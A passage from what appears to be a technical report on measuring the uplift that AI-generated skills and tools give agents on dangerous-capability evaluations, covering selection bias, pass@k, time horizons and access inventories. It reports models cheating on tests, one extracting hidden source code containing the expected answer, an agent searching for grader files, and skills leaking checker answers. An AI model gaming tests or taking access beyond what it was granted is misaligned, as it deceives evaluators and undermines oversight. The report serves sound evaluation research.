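If a component raises s from 0.7 to 0.8, the chance of completing the range rises from 4% to 13%, and the expected number of milestones from 2.2 to 3.5. An evaluator who counts only completions has about a 40% chance of seeing none in five runs of each arm. Counting milestones gives a much better chance of detecting the improvement.

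However, a milestone score is harder to interpret. Milestones differ in difficulty, so going from two to four may be a smaller advance than going from four to five. An agent that reaches eight of nine still hasn't stolen the data. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as progress, so an agent may lose credit if a new tool lets it skip two of the expected milestones.

Another problem is that each milestone depends on the ones before it. If s is 0.7, only 12% of runs get past the first six milestones, so a component that makes the seventh trivial will make no difference in almost nine runs out of ten, and five runs may easily show no effect. Evaluators can address this by adding runs that start partway along the chain, with the earlier steps already done. Those runs can show what the component does at that step, while the full runs show whether the agent would get there in practice.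 Evaluators should report full completions separately from milestones in any case, because completions are closer to the harm that the range represents.

### Tasks picked because they separate the arms

Tasks at the floor or ceiling can hide a component's effect, but keeping only the tasks on which the two arms differ can exaggerate it. Suppose a component does nothing, and the agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks in both arms, with one run per arm. The component arm will succeed and the baseline arm will fail on about 25 tasks. The measured uplift on those 25 tasks is 100 points, but on fresh runs it would average zero.

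The 103 tasks that Yang and colleagues picked out raise this problem in a milder form. They sort their seven models into a weak tier of three, a moderate tier of two and a frontier tier of two (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5), and average the uplift, which they call skill gain, within each tier. A tier benefits from a skill if

gain of the tier ≥ 0.10, and

gain of the tier − gain of the weak tier ≥ 0.10.

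A task and its skill form a "skill-sensitive" pair if the skill helps the frontier tier, or if the frontier tier already scores at least 0.95 without the skill and the skill helps the moderate tier. Pairs are discarded if the weak tier scores 0.80 or more with the skill, because they leave little room for improvement.

On the 103 pairs that pass, the frontier models gain 29.2 points on average and the weak models gain 1.2. The weakest, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, loses 8.8. Yang and colleagues read the weak models' records and found that in 86% of the failed runs, the model violated a requirement already stated in the skill. When a stronger model, Kimi K3, rewrote the skills with guidance on such failures, the three weak models scored 5.1 to 14.1 points higher than with the originals.

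The selection rule creates part of the gap between the tiers, because it admits only pairs where the stronger tier gained more. Chance could also contribute a lot, since each model ran only once per task and condition. On a pass-or-fail task, one lucky run by one of the two frontier models changes the tier's gain by 0.5, five times the threshold.

A later rerun gives some idea of the size of the problem. Gemma-4-E4B first scored 0.029 with the original skills, but it scored 0.104 when Yang and colleagues reran it with the same skills as the baseline for another experiment. If the 0.029 comes from the runs behind the 8.8-point loss, the model had scored about 0.117 without skills, and the rerun removes most of the apparent harm. It also cuts the benefit of Kimi K3's rewriting for this model from 14.1 points to 6.6. The other two weak models scored almost the same the second time, so selection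 may not be the whole explanation. Picking such pairs is reasonable for the study's main purpose, which was to find skills that weak models fail to use and try to repair them. But GPT-5.6 Luna's 31.1-point gain shouldn't be quoted as what skills add to a frontier model.

Choosing tasks with one set of runs and measuring uplift with another removes most of the bias. Reflection AI does this in an experiment on whether a monitor can tell when a planted hint has influenced a model's answer. It samples 30 responses to each problem with the hint and 30 without, and splits each 30 at random into 18 for choosing problems and 12 for measuring. With p and q as the rates of the influenced behaviour with and without the hint, it keeps a problem only if, among the 18,

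p − q > 1.96 × the standard error of (p − q).

It then computes its results from the 12, dropping problems whose effect among those 12 is zero or negative. This makes sense for scoring a monitor, since those problems give it nothing to detect. An estimate of uplift should keep them, because dropping them reintroduces the selection.

Selecting tasks by their baseline results alone needs the same care. An agent with a 50% chance on a task will fail two pilot runs in a row a quarter of the time. If the evaluator picks the task because it looks impossible and then reuses those two failures as the baseline arm, a useless component will seem to add 50 points. The pilot runs may guide the choice of tasks, but both arms need new runs afterwards.

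### The suites in use in late 2026

Public results from the AI Security Institute and Reflection AI show which tasks still leave models room to improve. The institute's figures cover the best models it had tested by the second half of 2025. Reflection AI's figures cover 13 open-weight models in the biology tests and a similar group in the cyber test.

| Test | Area | Best reported score | Human experts |
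|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Cyber | 50% | not given |
| Irregular's 50 challenges | Cyber | 62% | not given |
| Software tasks of over an hour | Autonomy | 42% | not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Biology | 56% | 21% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Biology | 61% | 31% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | Biology | 100% | not given |
| ABC-Bench, evading synthesis screening | Biology | 46% | not given |

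The AI Security Institute's easier tiers probably leave even less room for improvement now than when it published its figures, because stronger models have since appeared. In 2025, the institute found that models increasingly captured the first flag of one nine-flag range but rarely the second or third. A 2026 model may not show the same pattern. The top models of 2025 also completed over 60% of 11 RepliBench tasks, up from under 5% for the best model of early 2023.

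A model can outscore experts on a test and still have plenty of room to improve. On the pathogen test, every model Reflection AI tried beat the experts' reference score, but the best got only 61%. That test is unsuitable for measuring components because the agent answers each question in one turn without tools, so a generated script can't affect the score. The biology tests that suit components are those where the agent works with programs and databases, but the room to improve on them is uneven. Three models completed the fragment-design task in every scored attempt, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten of its target sequences at least once.

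One simple way to keep a task useful is to give the agent less information, as in the hard version of the institute's test of plasmid design (a plasmid is a small ring of DNA). In the easy version, the agent receives the database keys of the sequences it has to fetch, and models reached 100%. In the hard version, it has to work out which sequences it needs, and models were still improving. A generated search tool could show uplift only on the hard version.

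For AI research, the institute uses simplified research-and-development tasks meant to show whether AI could greatly speed up its own development. There is almost no difference between home tasks and matched tasks here, because many generated components are made to read logs, run experiments and repair code, which is also much of the work of building AI systems.

Reflection AI states that its cyber score depends on the harness as much as on the model, since the tools, prompts, context length and command limit all affect it. The suite is therefore suitable for testing components, because the score responds to changes in the harness. But Reflection AI used the public version of its own harness, Mirror, without tuning it for security work, so a generated component may get credit for filling a gap that any competent security harness would have filled. This is another reason to give both arms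 the standard tools.

Reflection AI also argues that a better harness probably wouldn't change the results much on the hardest group, ten long scenarios called CyScenarioBench. In a separate external test by Irregular, Beam completed none of these scenarios end to end but solved 43% to 60% of the individual tasks, depending on the category. The argument may be right, but it is based on the scenarios' difficulty, not on an experiment with another harness. An older case shows how wrong such guesses can be. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Gains of that size aren't typical. The institute's improved scaffold, for example, added nearly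 10 points on its cyber tasks after two weeks of work.

### Keeping the test tasks unseen

If the comparison tasks leak into the component, they create false uplift. If they were in the model's training data, both arms score higher, which leaves less room for improvement over the baseline and makes real uplift harder to see. Private tasks prevent this second problem. Irregular doesn't publish its challenges, for example, so a model can't have memorized public solutions to them. But even private tasks can leak into a component if the system that writes it practises on them.

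Yang and colleagues' automatic check for leaked answers can still miss a lot. It collects distinctive names and decimal numbers that appear in the hidden tests or the reference solution but not in the public task, and rejects a rewritten skill that introduces one such number or two such names. However, it allows anything the rewriting model could have read in the scorer's output from an earlier attempt. In their five-round experiment, each model revises a skill for a task and then tries the same task again. One skill that finally passed a spreadsheet task named the exact two cells to fill. They openly describe this as adaptation to a single task. It works for that purpose, but it isn't evidence that the skill would help with other spreadsheet tasks.

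Evaluators should therefore split dangerous-capability suites into practice and test tasks by whole environment. Nine milestones on one range share machines, addresses and passwords. If the component's author practises on the first four and the evaluator tests on the other five, notes about the network will carry over. The test milestones should come from a range the author has never entered. The evaluator should also keep the scorer out of the sandbox. In the fragment-design task, Beam searched for files whose names suggested graders, tests or expected answers. It found none, but a component that improves file search could make such a search succeed.

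### How far a test task stands for real harm

Barnett and Thiergart point out that an agent that scores 60% on one set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set. They treat success in testing as a lower bound on what the agent can do, since freer conditions might allow approaches that the evaluator never tried. The AI Security Institute warns that test results can also overstate what an agent can do, because RepliBench tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several stages in sequence without being noticed.

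Reflection AI calls strong capture-the-flag performance necessary but not sufficient evidence of real offensive uplift. It is insufficient because the challenges have planted flags and no active defenders. But calling it necessary is too strong, since an agent that finishes none of the challenges might still save a skilled attacker days of work on one step.

Measured uplift can mislead when a component's effect depends on features that differ between the test and a real attack. A generated script that searches every file for strings shaped like flags would raise the score on many challenges but would not help against a real company, which has no flags. A component that makes an agent's activity less conspicuous would not raise the score on a range that nobody monitors, but it could determine whether a real intrusion succeeds. For every matched task, the evaluator should therefore record which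 step of the threat scenario the task represents and which obstacles of the real step it leaves out. Zero uplift on a task is not evidence of safety if the component addresses one of the missing obstacles.

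## Measuring new reach and longer unaided work

An average success rate can hide a change in reach, as the earlier ten-task example showed. That matters for dangerous tasks because someone who wants to break into a network may need only one success and may not care how many attempts it takes.

### Two tasks, ten attempts

The usual tool for telling new reach from greater reliability is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts don't affect each other,

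pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a component raises the success rate per attempt from 20% to 60% on task A, and from 0% to 5% on task B.

| | Baseline, k = 10 | Component, k = 10 | Uplift at k = 1 | Uplift at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 89% | 99.99% | +40 pp | +11 pp |
| Task B | 0% | 40% | +5 pp | +40 pp |

When the agent gets one attempt, the component seems to help far more on task A than on task B. With ten attempts, most of the gain on A disappears because the baseline agent usually solves A within ten attempts. The gain on B grows from 5 points to 40, so only B counts as new reach.

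The evaluator can see this only by looking at each task separately. Averaged over both tasks, the uplift is 22.5 points at k = 1 and about 25 points at k = 10, so coverage (pass@k averaged over tasks) shows nearly the same uplift as the ordinary success rate.

To estimate pass@k, the evaluator runs n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use the standard formula

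estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 12 attempts and k = 5, there are 792 possible groups, and 126 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 126/792 = 84%. Putting the observed rate of 3/12 straight into the first formula gives 76%. That shortcut is too low on average, because pass@k climbs steeply when p is small and then flattens, so guessing p too low does more damage than guessing it too high.

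The estimate is unstable when n is only slightly larger than k. Wei and colleagues run 12 attempts per task and report k up to 10. At k = 10, a single success in 12 attempts gives an estimate of 10/12, or 83%. The true value for task B with the component is 40%, but 12 attempts would give an estimate of 0% slightly more than half the time and at least 83% otherwise. Over a hundred tasks, these errors largely cancel. For a single dangerous task, the evaluator needs many more attempts than k.

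The right k also depends on the target. Someone cracking a program on their own computer can reset it and retry as often as they like. A login page that locks the account after several failures doesn't allow that, and for such targets Wei and colleagues set k to 1. But an attacker who needs to break into only one of a hundred companies, no matter which, has a hundred first attempts, so pass@k can matter there too.

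### How small a chance still counts as reach

Wei and colleagues found that the success rate on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges kept rising as they raised k, but by less each time. They note that such results often follow a curve of the form exp(−a/k^b), with a and b positive. This curve approaches 100% as k grows, without levelling off earlier, so it can't show where an agent's reach ends. Since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off for what counts as within reach.

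In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set an explicit threshold. They count a solution path as available if the model produces it with probability at least ε, and they prove that a tool can make new paths available. Suppose a problem requires the output of a function whose results look like m random bits. A model that can run the function gets the output directly, while one that can only write text has to guess, with a 2^−m chance of being right, or about one in a million for 20 bits. Lin and Xu also argue that tools make more solutions feasible within a limited token budget. A short program can check ten million cases, while working through the same checks in words would overflow any context window.

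Both arguments are about having a way to run code at all. In most comparisons of generated components, the baseline agent already has one, so it could in principle write the same script itself. Saving the script changes how often the agent has it. Suppose an agent writes a working script in 1% of runs, solves the task in half of those runs, and never solves it without the script. Its success rate is 0.5% and its pass@10 is 5%. With the script saved, they rise to 50% and 99.9%. An evaluator with a normal budget would call this new reach, yet with 1,000 attempts the baseline agent would have had a 99% chance of solving the task at least once. So a claim of new reach should always include the number of attempts and the budget per attempt for the baseline agent.

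There is some experimental evidence that tools extend reach in this practical sense. Lin and Xu gave two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. The version with a Python interpreter solved some problems that the text-only version never solved, and these made up 15.4% of the set. It failed on another 1.8% that the text-only version did solve. However, Lin and Xu had also trained the tool-using version further, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the interpreter.

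*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to a frozen-weights comparison. It tests one untrained base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without a prompt that invites it to write Python and see the results. Pass@k was higher with code on all four mathematics benchmarks. At large k, the base model with code also did better than a version further trained to use code. This is decent evidence that changing the harness alone can extend a model's reach. But the study used a human-made interpreter and competition mathematics, so it doesn't show that components written by an AI system do the same.

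Lin and Xu's experiment also showed losses, although they prove that a tool never takes anything away. Their proof relies on the model being able to ignore the tool. It holds if a path counts as reachable whenever its probability is above zero, but not if the probability must exceed a higher cut-off, because an agent that uses a new tool in most of its attempts tries the old method less often. Evaluators should therefore count the tasks an agent can no longer do as well as those it newly can.

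Agents are also limited by the number of steps in each attempt. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, vary both limits using a measure called PASS@(k,T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of rounds of interaction with the environment. They use it to compare agents before and after retraining. If the two curves converge as k grows, retraining has only made the agent more reliable. If the gap widens, retraining has extended the agent's reach, which is what they found for agents that use tools. The same method works for a component. A script that only saves steps will show a gain at T = 10 that shrinks at T = 40, even if the gain at T = 10 persists over any number of attempts.

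### Counting the tasks that cross over

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*, give enough detail to separate reach from reliability. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each of 86 SkillsBench tasks with no skill, with the human-written skill, and with a skill the same model had evolved from the human-written one. During evolution, a fresh agent tries each candidate skill in a new container, and the search stops once a candidate earns full marks from the hidden checker.

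| Result over three runs | No skill | Human-written skill | Evolved skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all three | 12 tasks | 37 tasks | 56 tasks |
| Passed one or two | 27 tasks | 22 tasks | 12 tasks |
| Passed none | 47 tasks | 27 tasks | 18 tasks |

The human-written skills brought 23 tasks from no passes to at least one, while three tasks that had passed before stopped passing altogether. After evolution, 19 tasks newly passed all three runs, but 15 of them had already passed once or twice with the human-written skill. Liu and colleagues conclude that evolution is better at making half-working procedures reliable than at solving tasks that always failed with the original skill.

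Counting passes instead of tasks makes the split look more even. The evolved skills produced 40 more passes than the human-written ones. Between 17 and 22 of those came from nine tasks that had never passed with the human-written skill, so by this count about half the gain was new reach.

Both counts probably overstate the benefit of the evolved skills. For each task, Liu and colleagues kept whichever skill did better in the same runs they report, so no task could get worse and every lucky run with an evolved skill added to the measured gain. When they used the evolved skill for every task, the gain fell from 40 passes to 21. Three runs are also too few to show that a task is out of reach, since an agent with a 20% chance of passing fails three times in a row about half the time. The search had also used the checker's verdicts on these same tasks, so the nine new successes aren't evidence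 that the agent can now solve others like them.

### Can an agent keep extending its own reach?

If an agent can write components that extend its reach, it may be able to use that new reach to write better ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues set out when such a process has to slow down. Imagine an agent that revises a program in rounds, with a quality score that can't go above a ceiling B. If V₀ is the first draft's score and η₁, η₂ and so on are the expected gains from each round, then

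η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If the first draft scores 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.9, later gains can total at most 0.5, so at most five rounds can add 0.1 each. As long as the set of changes the agent can reach is fixed, the ceiling is fixed too, and the gains must shrink towards zero. They can avoid this only if the set keeps growing, and even then they may shrink.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then assume that rewriting the harness can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay frozen, but that frozen weights still set a limit that no harness the model can build will exceed. They acknowledge that nobody has measured either. If both assumptions are right, a system with frozen weights must level off eventually but may improve in jumps before that. The second assumption clearly fails when the harness can change the weights, as in SEAL, a system where the model writes its own training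 data.

The inequality is sound, but diminishing gains on a fixed test don't show that the reachable set is fixed. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so those gains must shrink whether or not the agent's reach is growing.

The data from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have this problem. Their agents had up to four rounds to work on each of 55 software repairs. Over the three later rounds, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. But solved tasks contribute zeros to those averages, and the tasks still unsolved are the harder ones. The loop also stopped as soon as a task passed, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done. The experiment varied only the model and the feedback between rounds and gave the agent no new tools, so it can't test whether a new harness extends reach.

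They also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed declined from commit to commit. But 9,395 programming sessions from before AI tools show the same pattern, so the decline may just reflect that people tend to make the big changes first and polish afterwards.

To settle the matter, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that they have not run. It keeps the model fixed and gives the agent progressively more capable harnesses:

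- S0: no tools
- S1: the agent can run tests
- S2: it can also search the code
- S3: it can also write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds

Every harness faces the same tasks, and the agent completes every round even after passing. The experimenters would record the gain per round and the coverage, a stand-in for the reachable set. They predict that coverage will plateau within S0, S1 and S2, that it will plateau higher for harnesses that add real reach, and that the plateau can rise during a run only in S3. If coverage is the same at every level, these harnesses don't extend reach and the hypothesis is wrong. The hypothesis also fails if the gains at every level decline as gains from human editing do, regardless of the agent's reach.

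The experiment has to keep S2 and S3 separate. An agent that can run commands can usually write scripts, so the harness would have to delete anything the agent made in S1 and S2 after each round. In S3, the attempts aren't interchangeable, because the agent may have a useful tool on its seventh attempt that it lacked on its first, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply. One remedy is to save a copy of the agent's tools at several points and run a fresh set of independent attempts from each copy.

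*SkillEvolBench* (2026) already works somewhat like this. An agent builds a skill library while working through a set of tasks. The benchmark then freezes the library and reruns those tasks to test whether the library helps with the work it came from. It also tests the library on held-out tasks that change the context, add traps or combine several skills. Gains on the held-out tasks would be better evidence of new reach, because the agent can't have saved their answers.

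### What the agent can touch

Reach can also mean the systems and data that an agent has access to. A generated tool may come with permissions that the agent didn't have before, but these won't change any success rate if no test task needs them. The evaluator can find such changes by making an access inventory before and after installing the component. The inventory lists the systems the agent can act on, its permissions there, the credentials it can use and the network destinations it can contact.

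The build helper from the earlier example might restart crashed programs by registering them with the host computer, and resume downloads with a saved token for a storage site.

| | Without the helper | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Build container | Build container, host computer |
| Permissions | Run programs during the session | Also keep programs running afterwards |
| Credentials | None | Token for the storage site |
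| Network destinations | Package server | Package server, storage site |

A script that runs inside the agent's own sandbox with the agent's own permissions adds nothing to this list. A tool adds entries when the harness runs it outside that sandbox or when it carries a credential.

Some entries are dangerous only in combination. If the token also allows uploads, a program that outlives the session could keep sending files out after everyone thinks the job is over. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, so checking every pair soon becomes impractical. It is easier to list what each tool can read and where it can send data, then look for chains that lead from something sensitive to somewhere outside.

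Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that auditors must be able to list a harness's parts before they can audit it. The Inspect framework helps because its users define the tools and the container in versioned files, which supply much of the "before" list. But Inspect doesn't record whether the agent extended its own abilities during a task, so the "after" list must also draw on the container's final state and the network logs.

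Even a complete list of an agent's permissions doesn't cover access that the agent takes without permission. When METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. A list of the access the testers meant to grant would not have included that code.

The inventory also doesn't measure skill. A page of instructions for exploiting a common software flaw gives the agent no new permissions, credentials or destinations, but it could raise the success rate on an intrusion task from 0% to 50%. Conversely, a token for a payroll database may leave every score unchanged and still be the most dangerous part of a component. Evaluators therefore need both the inventory and task scores. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how long a task the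 model could handle and separately judged that there were no risk-critical changes in its "affordances", roughly what it has the means to do.

### Time horizons

For autonomy, the most widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR hires professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

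P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × log₂(t / h))).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how steeply the success rate falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the success rate is 50%.

Suppose a component lengthens the horizon from 2 hours to 3, and β is 0.8. For a 4-hour task,

without the component: 1 / (1 + exp(0.8 × log₂(4/2))) = 31%

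with the component: 1 / (1 + exp(0.8 × log₂(4/3))) = 42%.

On a 15-minute task, the same component would raise the success rate only from 92% to 95%.

Current models seem to have flatter slopes than this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% and 80% horizons from METR's data file, and each pair determines a slope:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.54 |
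| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.41 |

With a slope of 0.5, the component in the example raises success on the 4-hour task from 38% to 45%, a gain of 7 points instead of 11. When the slope is flat, a small gain in success also lengthens the horizon a lot. If a component raises the success rate at the old horizon from 50% to 55% and shifts the whole curve without changing its slope, the horizon grows by 19% when β is 0.8 and by 32% when β is 0.5.

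Evaluators should report both the 50% and 80% horizons because a component can affect them differently. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4. A note-keeping component might similarly help an agent complete some very long jobs without making it much more dependable on ordinary ones.

A component can lengthen an agent's time horizon without bringing new tasks within reach. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a component made the agent fully reliable on the mixed third, its success rate on these tasks would rise from about 50% to 67% and its horizon would lengthen, but it would still fail the tasks it had always failed.

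The horizon is also different from the time an agent can run unattended. METR says agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. It also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A component that restarts the agent whenever it stops could keep it running all week without changing the horizon.

METR (2026) also used the horizon to compare its own two harnesses with much more elaborate commercial ones. METR's harnesses are ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts and reads the result, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them. METR resampled the results many times and counted how often the commercial harness did better. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is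 statistically significant.

METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times its original budget of 8 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the commercial harnesses' results. A likelier explanation, which METR suggests, is that developers built these harnesses for people who check in on the work, while METR's tests run with nobody there. The results suggest that a more sophisticated harness doesn't necessarily lengthen the horizon. But METR compared complete harnesses, and a single component aimed at a specific weakness could still have a larger effect.

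### When the horizon stops working

METR (2026) said in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and its chart now carries a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Above 16 hours, the fitted curve depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumption that the logistic shape continues. If a baseline agent has a 12-hour horizon and a component lengthens it by half, the new figure of 18 hours falls outside the reliable range. The evaluator can still compare success rates on the longest tasks, but shouldn't turn the difference into a number of hours.

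Both arms must also use the same version of the suite. When METR changed its tasks and software in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Cheating is a more serious problem. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested in ReAct, and the estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how those attempts count:

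| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes measures the ability to find flaws in a test, an ability that may itself be worrying but that the task wasn't meant to measure.

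Comparing two arms doesn't solve this problem, because a component can change how often the agent cheats. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. Suppose a generated skill for searching files makes it easier to find hidden answers. The skill would appear to lengthen the horizon if cheating counted as success, but could appear to shorten it if cheating counted as failure, since the agent would abandon honest attempts that might have worked. Evaluators should therefore report the cheating rate in each arm and calculate the difference between arms under all three ways of treating cheating. If the component appears to help under one and hurt under another, the experiment hasn't shown whether it makes the agent more capable.

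### Counting interventions

The horizon comes from tests with no human input, so it doesn't show how much help the agent would need to finish a job. An evaluator can measure that by letting a person step in and counting how often they do. Suppose each arm attempts the same 20 jobs:

| | Baseline arm | Component arm |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 18 | 18 |
| Interventions | 27 | 9 |
| Jobs finished without help | 6 | 12 |

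The component does not change the completion rate, but it raises the share of jobs that the agent finishes alone from 30% to 60%. That is a large change for someone who wants to run hundreds of agents at once, because human attention may be what limits the operation.

The count means little unless the helper follows the same rules in both arms. The evaluator should decide in advance when the helper may step in (for example, only when the agent asks or has made no progress for 30 minutes) and what they may say. If possible, the helper shouldn't know which arm they are watching, since people may be quicker to help an agent they expect to fail.

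Evaluators should separately count interventions that give permission, supply missing information, correct the agent or take over the work, because a component that only removes the need for permission hasn't made the agent better at the work. In METR's tests with Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. A helper could deal with such a pause by answering "yes". Telling the agent which file contains a bug is a much bigger contribution.

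A lower count can also be misleading if the component discourages the agent from asking for help it needs. The finished jobs would then contain more errors, so someone who doesn't know which arm produced each job should check them all and record every mistake that timely intervention would have prevented.

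## What first tests of generated components have found

Most of the direct evidence on generated components concerns skills that an agent writes for itself. In the main experiments, the uplift from these skills ranges from about −11 to +15 percentage points. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in what the agent had seen and tried before it wrote the skill.

### Skills written without practice

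SkillsBench includes a test of self-written skills, which Li and colleagues ran in three commercial harnesses. Each task takes two sessions. In the first, a creator agent gets the task and its files without the human-written skills. It has one other skill installed, Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and is instructed to write skills for this type of task without solving the task itself. In the second session, a new agent attempts the task with the generated skills in place of the human-written ones. It doesn't see the creator's reasoning.

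| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1 pp) | 61.2% (+18.2 pp) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3 pp) | 66.5% (+19.7 pp) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5 pp) | 60.8% (+24.8 pp) |

In each configuration, at most 8 of the 261 runs with self-written skills are missing. Even if all eight had passed, they would add only 3 points, so the missing runs can't account for the losses.

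An earlier edition of SkillsBench, from February 2026, reported an average loss of only 1.3 points, the figure Jiang and colleagues cite. It tested five configurations with older models, and the results ranged from −5.6 points for GPT-5.2 in Codex to +1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. In that edition, the agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task, apparently in one continuous session, since the software of the time couldn't run two separate ones. The agent would still have had everything it learned while writing its notes, even if it never reread them. In the newer design, the solver has to find and open the skill to get any of that. The change removed a benefit that may have offset some of the harm, but the models and tasks changed as well, so nobody can tell how much of the larger loss comes from the design.

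### What went wrong in the audited runs

Li and colleagues read the records of twelve solver runs to find out why self-written skills did so badly. They mostly picked tasks on which the conditions differed sharply, so the sample can reveal causes but not how common each is.

Often the agent never opened the skill. In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 audited runs show no sign that the agent listed, read or mentioned the generated skills. Li and colleagues point out that these harnesses bring human-written skills to the agent's attention automatically, which suggests that the generated ones may not have been installed in quite the same way. (The Gemini CLI records leave out what the agent's tools returned, so for that harness this is an inference from the agent's behaviour.)

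However, unopened skills can't explain an 11-point loss. If five-sixths of all the Codex runs ignored the skill and scored the same as the baseline, the remaining sixth would have to lose 6 × 11.3 = 68 points on average, which is impossible because the baseline was only 46.8%. Either the agent opened the skills more often outside the audited sample or something else differed between the two arms, and the audit doesn't show which.

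Writing the skill could also use up the trial before the agent submitted an answer, because in Claude Code the creator and the solver shared a single trial. On one task, which asks the agent to convert a 3D scene to the OBJ file format, the creator produced a correct export and checked it, but saved it in a temporary folder because the prompt told it not to solve the task. The trial ended while the agent was still writing the skill, so no answer was in place. Claude Code passes this task both with no skill and with the human-written one, so the failure is not evidence about the quality of the generated skill.

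Some skills contained confident errors. For the task of finding an object's mass from a 3D scan, the creator wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres, called this a "critical gotcha", and supplied a script that converted the units. Both solver runs used the script without checking it and submitted a mass that was off by three orders of magnitude, though every other step was correct. This task's checker at first rejected answers based on millimetres, so the failure may be due as much to the checker as to the skill. A clearer example comes from a task about measuring vital signs by radar. The creator wrote a single script whose limits on plausible values were too loose to catch its own implausible output, while the human-written skill cross-checks the result with a second method.

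The clearest success came from leaked answers. On a task about stopping a web page's layout from shifting, Claude Code passed every run with the generated skill and none with the human-written one. The generated skill's creator had worked inside the sandbox that the checker later graded. The skill named the page's exact faulty parts, listed every identifier the checker looks for, and gave the order of fixes.

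An evaluator should respond to these causes differently. Unopened skills and lost working time can hide uplift because the component was not fairly tested. The evaluator can require the agent to open the skill, and can give the writing session its own sandbox and budget. Leaked answers create false uplift, so the evaluator should test on tasks the creator has never seen. A confidently stated error does reduce performance, but one trial run and a correction might remove it, so it is weak evidence about what the agent could write with practice.

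### When agents open their own skills and gain nothing

*FinSkillBench* found that agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs, yet the mean score changed by only 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to +0.011). Agents' failure to open the skills therefore cannot be the only reason the skills made so little difference.

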